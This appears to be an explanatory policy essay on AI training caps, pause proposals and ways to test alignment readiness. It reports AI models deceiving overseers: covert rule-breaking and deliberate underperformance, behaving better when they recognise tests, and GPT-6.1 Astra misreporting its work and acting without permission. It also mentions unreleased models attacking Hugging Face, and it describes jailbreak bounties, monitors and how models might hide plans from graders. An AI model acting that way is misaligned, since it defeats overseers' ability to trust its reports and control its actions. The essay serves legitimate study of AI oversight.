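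This lack of precedent counts against readiness tests less than it might seem to. Nobody who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention expected anthrax weapons to become safe one day, so they had no reason to include a readiness test. But it does mean diplomats would have to draft an AI clause with no proven text to copy, about risks on which their experts disagree.

In the paper, Finke proposes starting the restrictions now and writing the test later. The proposal draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would put the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. By the time governments wrote those conditions, they would also have seen how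 safety research fares under a cap.

Finke's recommended agreement would work as follows.

1. The cap lasts for five years. In that time the signatories set up an organisation that proposes the relaxation conditions and will later judge whether they have been met.
2. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The signatories have to accept the conditions. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two more or let it end.
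4. A country may withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period for withdrawal is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took around four months, so the signatories would have about that long to respond. In a collection of 86 international agreements, 28% had a notice period of four months or less. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

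The default rule is the weak point because a government that wants the cap gone can reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse the extension, and let the agreement expire. To prevent this, governments that want to keep the cap would have to accept whatever conditions that government would sign, however lax. So although Finke ranks accuracy first, the design works like a fixed end date unless all signatories still want a limit in year five. Gan's model suggests they may not, since with its original inputs, cooperation between two rivals breaks down in the second year. Finke suggests letting an agreed subset of signatories approve the conditions, which would stop a single government from blocking them.

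The cap could also become much less effective during the five years before any test exists. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would improve 243-fold in that time. The signatories would therefore need either a much lower cap or a rule for reducing it while the new organisation did its work.

### Raising the cap in steps

Finke expects the signatories to raise the cap in steps, each with its own condition, until it no longer restrains anyone. Suppose the first increase is from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers train models of the new size, examiners study them, and the cap rises to 9 × 10^26 only if those models pass. Each decision then rests on evidence from models a third as large as the next ones. This partly solves the problem of testing defences against models that nobody may build. A false pass also does less damage, because it allows models three times larger instead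 of a hundred times larger. Tests at one size can still miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly at the next.

Lifting the cap all at once is risky because companies can keep buying chips to serve customers while it lasts. After a three-year cap, compute would jump roughly ninety-fold, equivalent to about 21 months of uncapped progress. Developers could then make up the entire delay caused by the cap in the time they need for one training run.

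The AI Futures Project calls such accumulated compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. Its Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the two countries would arrange in advance for chips to be destroyed if the deal broke down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put large groups of chips under inspection but let them keep running existing models, so the stock of compute could keep growing under that treaty too.

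Raising the cap in steps spreads out the jump in compute, but it takes longer than one might expect because factories keep making chips while the cap rises. The table compares three schedules for the period after a three-year cap, assuming developers pass every test on the first attempt and chip supply keeps growing at its old rate of 4.5-fold a year.

| How fast the cap rises | Years until it no longer binds | Yearly growth in effective scale (13.5-fold without a cap) |
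|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | Never | 13.5-fold |
| 3-fold every six months | About 6.5 | 27-fold |
| 10-fold every six months | About 1.5 | 300-fold |

Any schedule that lets the cap catch up with the supply of chips has to let AI advance faster than it would have with no cap. A regulator who won't accept that can raise the cap only as fast as chip supply grows, which is 4.5-fold a year. AI then advances at its old speed but stays 21 months behind where it would have been, and the cap never ends. Slower chip production during the cap would ease the choice, but it would badly hurt chip makers and everyone who wants to use existing AI. I expect most governments would find that they had to decide on chip production at the start, because the chips will already exist by the time of the first increase.

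### When several defences must all be ready

Most of the proposed conditions contain several requirements. The signatories of the Statement want scientific consensus and public support, and Finke wants conditions for three kinds of danger. Suppose a cap ends only when alignment, computer security and biodefence have each passed a test, and each has a 70% chance of passing by the end of 2030. If the three results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

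0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. Supporters who thought each defence would probably be ready in time should still expect the cap to outlast 2030. To give the whole set a 70% chance, each test would need a chance of about 89%.

The results would probably not be independent. If better AI tools helped all three defences, they would tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that all three passed could be as high as 70%. If the defences competed for the same money and staff, that chance could be as low as 10%. A defence that failed in 2030 could also pass later. If each one that failed had another 70% chance over a second period of the same length, the chance that all three had passed by the end of it would be 0.91^3, or 75%.

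Errors also add up. If each test wrongly fails a ready defence one time in ten, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three defences will fail its test even when all are ready. But a joint rule guards well against false passes, because the cap is lifted too early only if every weak defence wrongly passes its test.

Whether failing one test should keep the cap in place depends on the harm that could follow. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even terrible AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but not a takeover by misaligned AI. If they are right, failing the alignment test should be enough to keep the cap, while failing one of the others might not be. Requiring any two of the three tests would raise the chance of ending the cap by 2030 from 34% to 78%, but that includes a 15% chance that the cap ends with alignment unready. Requiring alignment and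 at least one other test would give a 64% chance and avoid that outcome, as far as the alignment test can be trusted.

A failed test could also trigger a narrower restriction. If only biodefence fell short, regulators could raise the cap but keep models with advanced biological skills inside approved laboratories. This would work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who stole a copy could remove the safeguards, so the AI company's computer security would have to pass a test before anyone relied on the restriction.

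One practical reason to keep the list of requirements short is that AI companies can work on alignment themselves but cannot make ten thousand hospitals replace their old software. The hospitals lose little directly if the cap stays. A joint test might push AI companies to pay for the upgrades, which would be good. Otherwise, a cap meant to be temporary could last as long as the slowest hospitals put off the work.

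## Limits with no planned end, and defence without limits

People who propose a fixed end date or a readiness test assume that the limit should end. Some people think the most dangerous kinds of AI should stay off limits indefinitely, because defences may never catch up. Others expect limits to do more harm than good and would work on defence instead of limiting compute.

### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. A system that lacks one of the three can still be a useful tool. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does little else. In his view, a system with all three would be a second intelligent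 species that people could not control. He thinks many of the dangers, such as a handful of companies absorbing most of the economy, would remain even if researchers solved alignment, so passing an alignment test would not be enough to reopen the gates.

The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human propose example caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, which is roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The US government would start by asking companies to stop any larger runs. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and any cluster of about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency would later take over the limits.

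Aguirre counts the compute used to train an older model towards the total for any new model trained on its output. If a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model on text written by an older model that took 8 × 10^26, the new model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceeds the limit. This closes a loophole, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

The gates may already be too late for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI probably trained it on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, according to the statistician William Fithian in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. At the speed of an H100, that comes to 4–6 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer chips are faster, so Astra could be over the limit.

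Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that were safe "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". He also wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to raise it. Such proofs may never be found, and he does not explain how humanity would decide, so in practice the limit might never be lifted. The US might lift its pause sooner, for a reason unrelated to safety, if other countries refused to join.

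### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason to doubt that defence will catch up in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been helpful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. Cities could hardly survive for long in such a world, and no government could make people forget the method.

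Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police cannot reliably stop people before they act, countries cannot reliably solve their shared problems, and a few people will always want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom does not claim to know that such a technology is possible. If it is, he sees two general remedies: far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. He recognises that a tyrant could also use such a system.

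Surveillance of this kind has no natural end, because the dangerous knowledge doesn't go away. It could safely stop only if someone invented a defence about as cheap and widespread as the weapon. But the hypothesis covers all technology and doesn't by itself support a training cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mentions that Bostrom has since listed ways an AI pause could backfire, including the build-up of unused compute.

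### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train large models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but lack some operations that training needs. Governments would register and monitor the older chips until the new ones had replaced them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

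The plan relies on the fact that few companies can supply a chip factory. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German company. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can check on the other.

Some inference-only chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to encode a model's parameters in the layout of a chip's metal wires. Such chips make little commercial sense while a better model appears every few months, but a pause would remove that problem. But if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the chips' owners could not retrain it and might have to scrap the chips.

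*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an estimate that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. In its first years, the pause would therefore depend on inspectors watching ordinary chips. It would also end slowly, because factories would have to start making training chips again. A slow end would avoid the sudden jump in compute that comes when an ordinary training cap is lifted, but it would make a false fail more harmful, since useful AI would arrive years after governments had found it safe.

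One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, calls the pause "temporary but durable" in the Nautilus interview. The summary gives no condition for ending it, but the English version in Mint suggests "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training chips for work they had declared in advance. That work could produce the evidence for a decision to end the pause, if governments agreed beforehand what to look for.

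### Why the monitoring has to grow

As algorithms improve, Aguirre's agency would have to keep lowering the FLOP limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The table starts from his limit of 10^27 FLOP and shows how many H100s could reach the lowered limit in about three months.

| Years after the limit begins | Limit if efficiency triples each year | H100s needed | H100s needed if efficiency rises 1.8-fold a year |
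|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 5 | 800 |

Five H100s fit in a single server, so at the standard rate of improvement, an agency maintaining the limit for ten years would end up looking for individual machines, most of them doing harmless work. At the slower rate, it would be looking for clusters that fill a room, which is difficult but much less intrusive. The limit itself might slow the rate further.

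The hardwired pause has a milder form of the same problem, because it leaves fewer training chips to hide. Fithian points out that the 100,000 chips Astra needed would be hard to conceal. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 400 such chips could match Astra after five years. Inspectors who had found 99.9% of a million chips would still have missed 1,000. So the pause could last a decade only if algorithms improved slowly or the search for old chips missed almost nothing.

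Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal for American and Chinese inspectors to work inside each other's AI companies and read their internal messages, work logs and code. That might work for a few large companies. For everyone else, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automated checks on what chips are computing, including whether AI models are doing forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so governments could be confident in these checks only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters, and the checks would miss any research in a secret data centre.

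Limits on training also don't cover what developers can do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can sometimes perform like a frontier model if it tries a problem many times or reasons at length. Aguirre's cap on running speed partly addresses this. Inference-only chips would allow such repeated attempts and long reasoning, although governments could at least choose which models the chips run.

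A permanent limit on capability therefore does need surveillance that grows as efficiency rises. Even an imperfect limit could gain several years, but "indefinite" is a poor description because the limit would probably fail at some point, and nobody would have planned for that.

A long pause also prolongs exposure to the risks of existing models. In the scenario that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models, a twelve-month pause adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while it lasts, but reduces later risk by 0.201 because compute keeps growing and developers then pass through the dangerous stages faster. If compute doesn't grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds risk. The hardwired pause would stop the growth of training compute, so unless it were permanent, its value would have to come from what researchers learned and what defenders built in the meantime.

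### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means spreading defences so widely that no single failure brings down the whole system. If an attack disables one hospital, for example, the others keep working. They also argue that drastic measures meant to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

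Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets a high bar for such measures. Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes its three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A measure need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the case for it should be. A training cap has at least the first two. Aguirre's opening step, in which the president's administration asks companies to stop on national security grounds, comes close to the third.

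Narayanan and Kapoor consider nonproliferation, or trying to keep a technology out of dangerous hands, brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those efforts could focus on enriched uranium. ASML's machines may be as good a chokepoint as uranium for building new models, as supporters of the hardwired pause would argue, but a finished model is a file, and anyone who steals a copy can run it on a small number of chips.

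Resilience requires many more people to act than limits do, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a major objection to their own view. A few governments could stop the production of training chips, while better computer security depends on thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies.

Opponents of limits also worry about who would control them and when they would end. The hardwired pause would keep today's leading companies ahead, and its own supporters warn in Mint that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from the 2023 debate, estimated a 10–50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That range is one person's guess, but it explains why some people oppose even a short pause.

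Some people who favour resilience also accept limits. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become harder to maintain as more developers enter the field.

### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives the most specific account of when defenders would do this work. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes using "adaptation buffers", which she calls "a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy". A buffer is the time between when a capability first appears, usually in a very expensive model, and when it becomes widely available. For example, if a leading company's model can first find flaws in hospital software in January, and by August anyone can download a model that does the same, hospitals have seven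 months to prepare.

Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, borrows Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, which leaves room for experiment and correction, and stasis, the attempt to keep the future under control. A buffer fits dynamism because it lets AI advance while defenders respond.

Seven months is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's lag, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, which anyone can download. The lag in dangerous skills could be longer if a company kept its best model private, and it would be close to zero if somebody stole an American model. If attackers had to wait for training costs to fall, defenders would have much more time than the months that open release leaves them. If efficiency triples each year, the cost of training a billion-dollar model would take just over four years to fall to ten million dollars.

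Whether a buffer of six or seven months is long enough depends on the defence. A software company can send a fix to millions of phones within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and replacing old hospital equipment takes years. Of these, only the software fix fits within the buffer, unless defenders begin before the capability appears.

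A training cap would tend to shorten the buffer, but governments could lengthen it without limiting compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed the general release of each new model by six months and gave hospitals and software companies early access, defenders could start work while Chinese developers had nothing new to copy.

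Buffers do much less against misaligned AI, which can cause harm before its release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so no buffer protected the company. People who fear an AI takeover have little reason to accept adaptation as a substitute for limits. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary security and human oversight will keep such systems in check, but this reply depends on their forecast that AI will remain a normal technology.

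### Preparing to pace AI without doing it yet

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster innovation, takes a position between the two camps. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. The institute responded with 23 recommendations that would prepare for pacing but not impose it.

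In its version, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, defence or new uses for existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

Most of the preparation is useful whether or not anyone paces AI. IFP wants better cyber and biological defences, a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. It also supports limits on compute, mainly China's, through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead.

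In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They want policies that would do little harm if the danger proves small, and they don't want a new regulator that a few companies could turn to their advantage. Their evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models put AI on a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration by August 2026.

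This approach imposes little burden, but it depends on noticing the threshold in time. IFP accepts that in some scenarios large jumps in capability could come weekly or even daily. A legislature that waited for the first jump before debating incentives would act far too late, so the law would have to set the threshold and the response beforehand. The same law could set out how the pacing ends, for example once the safety work has made the automated research safe enough to continue.

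### What evidence would favour a planned exit

Aguirre has said that a proof of safety for a general-purpose model would change his mind. Evidence that efficiency would keep tripling each year might also persuade him, because his limit would then become unenforceable within about a decade, and he would have good reason to prefer a supervised reopening in year six to a secret one in year nine. For someone persuaded by Bostrom, the most important evidence would be a cheap defence that works against threats nobody has seen yet. Air filters that remove any virus might be an example.

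Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner, who reject limits, should take a temporary one more seriously if there is evidence that defences are failing. Such evidence could be several dangerous abilities in a row reaching open models while most of the likely targets were still exposed, or an AI system escaping and ordinary security failing to contain it. Because they fear concentrated power and permanent controls, they would have especially strong reason to insist on a strict rule for ending the limit.

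## Testing whether alignment is ready

Before governments raise a training cap, they will want to know whether developers can control the larger models. AI companies already face a smaller version of this question each time they finish a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Eight had conditions for halting development, and nine for halting a release. Finke urges companies to also work out what evidence would be enough to go ahead, because a rule for raising a cap would need it.

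That evidence could come from behavioural tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, study of its inner workings, mathematical proof, or a reviewed argument that combines several of these.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could do something it shouldn't and counts how often it does. For example, testers might give the model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, then ask it to report how it finished. To pass, a model would need a rate of serious failures below a stated limit in situations its developer had not seen in advance.

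One of the largest published improvements comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

An improvement in one model does not guarantee that the next will behave as well. In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse on internal alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that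 might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the decision was good news on balance. The tests worked in this case, since they led OpenAI to hold back a model it had planned to sell.

A perfect score would be harder to interpret than a bad one. Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

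| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, over ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10 |

Three million trials are feasible. A developer running a thousand one-hour trials at a time would finish in 125 days. If one trial fails, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total to establish the same bound.

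The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million variations on a hundred situations reveal little about the hundred-and-first.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives reason to doubt. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they did so more often after the training against deception. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from models recognising the tests.

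Testers will still underestimate the failure rate if the model mistakes a small share of tests for real tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every thousand tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99.9% of three million trials, only the other 3,000 can reveal misbehaviour. The testers would expect about three failures and estimate a rate of one in a million, a thousand times too low. If the model recognises every test, running more trials won't reveal the misbehaviour.

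OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which the result blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers usually track this by reading the model's step-by-step reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To protect it, the company advises against showing the reasoning to the automated graders used in training. If graders punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

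### Resistance to deliberate misuse

In a second kind of test, developers pay people to attack a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that Finke uses as an example. Anthropic added two filters to its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, one to screen users' requests and one to screen answers as the model wrote them. The company invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question.

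Each tester had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answers. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions. The paper's summary gives the testing time as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720 hours. However, the system was far from usable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website.

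Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post on the results, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held for the first five days, longer than Finke reports. On the sixth and seventh days, four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Together the participants spent about 3,700 hours.

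The two trials took similar amounts of effort, so a rule that specified only the number of hours could have given either result. Several other things differed. The public probably faced lighter filters, since Anthropic had by then reduced the extra refusals to 0.38%. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. And Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have responded to attacks as it noticed them. A regulator would have to settle each of these points in advance. It would also have to limit how many harmless requests a system may refuse, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

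The defences have since improved. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the older filters missed attacks that looked harmless when the question and answer were read separately. They replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together, and then with a version that uses less compute because it checks every exchange quickly and examines only suspicious ones closely. The table counts methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

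| System | Queries from testers | Serious failures found | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Quick check, then a closer one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The numbers of failures are small, and if the first two systems had been equally strong, the second would still have had two or fewer failures by chance about a quarter of the time. The final version, which also reads signals from inside the model, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it produced no universal jailbreak.

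The paper reports that paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in the version with the quick check, but that experts outside the bounty programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. If the test for relaxing limits had relied on the paid testers alone, that version would have wrongly passed.

Results for a chatbot may also be a poor guide to the behavior of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a large public competition found widespread policy violations by AI agents. Even perfect resistance to misuse would leave most of the alignment question open, because a model that never helps a terrorist can still deceive its developer. This kind of test is most useful for deciding who may have access to a model, once there is other evidence that it was safe to train.

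### Explaining what happens inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from the computation inside it. It could in principle expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The readiness test that Finke suggests would require researchers to have a complete list of the "features", or distinct concepts, that explain a capable model's outputs. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to make this test precise.

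They are a long way from such a list. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the steps behind individual answers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it explained only part of how the model reached a single answer.

Much more modest tools are already in daily use. Cunningham and colleagues detect harmful content with linear probes, simple formulas that read a model's internal activity while it writes and need almost no extra computation. OpenAI runs similar classifiers on its most capable models and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system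 adds 20% to the computing cost of what it monitors.

These tools detect only what researchers have trained them to find. A probe trained on weapons questions won't detect a model that conceals its aims in a way nobody has labeled. An incomplete explanation of a model has a similar weakness. Even if researchers could explain 99% of what a model does, the other 1% could include deliberate deception, which might be rare and take up very little of the model's computation.

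Interpretability may help sooner by making behavioural tests more reliable. If researchers could find the internal signal a model uses to recognise a test, they could suppress it and run the trials again. The 3/*n* bound would then be informative, provided they had found the whole signal and changed nothing else.

### Formal guarantees

Finke's idea of requiring a mathematical proof draws on a three-step proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

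1. Researchers use interpretability to extract the algorithms that a model has learned.
2. They write the safety requirements in a formal language.
3. They attach a proof to the extracted program that it meets those requirements, so that a computer can check the proof before the program runs.

A condition for relaxing the limits could require all of this for AI systems useful enough to deliver a large share of the economic benefits of unrestricted ones. Without the usefulness requirement, a developer could pass with a proof about a program too simple to be useful.

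No developer has come close to this for a leading model. Writing the proof is probably no longer the obstacle. Anthropic says that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. But unlike the theorem, "does no serious harm" has no exact statement to prove. Researchers also can't yet extract a full algorithm from a large model, which is the first step. In its own sketches of safety arguments, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible.

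Narrower proofs look much more achievable. A developer might prove that the software around a model never opens a connection to an address outside an approved list. Unlike every other kind of evidence discussed here, the proof would also hold for a larger model, because it concerns only the surrounding software. But it would depend on the chips working as specified, and it would not rule out a model persuading an employee to copy something out by hand.

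### Reviewed safety cases

A safety case brings the other evidence together in one argument. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not lead to an AI system escaping the company's control", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might include that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors would notice an attempt. Reviewers then look for gaps. To pass, a case would have to convince independent reviewers that the chance of catastrophe was below a stated limit. Anthropic also describes a bound on that chance as the ideal conclusion, and expects a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

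The argument that a model is safe has to change as models improve. For a weak model, the developer only has to show that the model couldn't do serious harm if it tried. Once a model could do serious harm, the developer has to show that its controls would stop the model and, if the controls might fail, that the model wouldn't try.

In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

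- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, using versions of the model from partway through its training, and fix the weaknesses they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a member of staff and automatically pause a run before a model does harm, and records of what the model did should be impossible to alter.

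The proposal does not cover the release of a finished model and sets no acceptable overall level of risk. Mowshowitz doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today".

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, it therefore depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and keeps its models off the live internet. A safety case based on these measures is mainly an argument that the model can't get out, whatever its aims. That may be enough to justify one more training run, but it is weak evidence that alignment is ready, and it gets weaker as models become better at finding flaws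 in software.

Two critics doubt that reviewers could judge a safety case for a dangerous model at all. One is Austin Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York. He points out that engineers begin by specifying the conditions in which a system will operate. The list of conditions is short for an elevator but not for a general-purpose AI agent. Engineers also usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long 2026) argues that anyone who applies the method to advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work.

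Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the stronger objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and so would approve dangerous models. The essay appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which has itself proposed regulating companies by safety case. OpenAI's guidelines don't resolve this objection, because they list good practices without showing how much risk remains when a company follows all of them.

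### Testing below the cap, deciding above it

Except for a proof about the container, all this evidence would come from models trained under the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a model trained with that much compute completes three million clean trials. Even if the model never recognised a test, the bound of one in a million would not directly apply to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which might have abilities the smaller one lacked, including the ability to tell a test from real work.

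The usual reply is to raise the cap in small steps and test again at each one. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August 2026. After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

Small steps help because many abilities develop over a range of sizes. For example, language models acquired the ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt over roughly a fivefold increase in training compute. Examiners who tested after every threefold increase would have seen this ability partly formed, while a tenfold step could have skipped the whole change. But smaller steps take longer. If each step needs three months of testing, going from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP requires six months of testing in two tenfold steps, or fifteen months in five threefold steps.

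GPT-6.1 Astra was a close successor to a released model and still behaved worse, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even when the two differ only slightly. But OpenAI noticed the worse behavior because it tested again. If future failures are as visible as this one, repeated testing should catch most of them before release.

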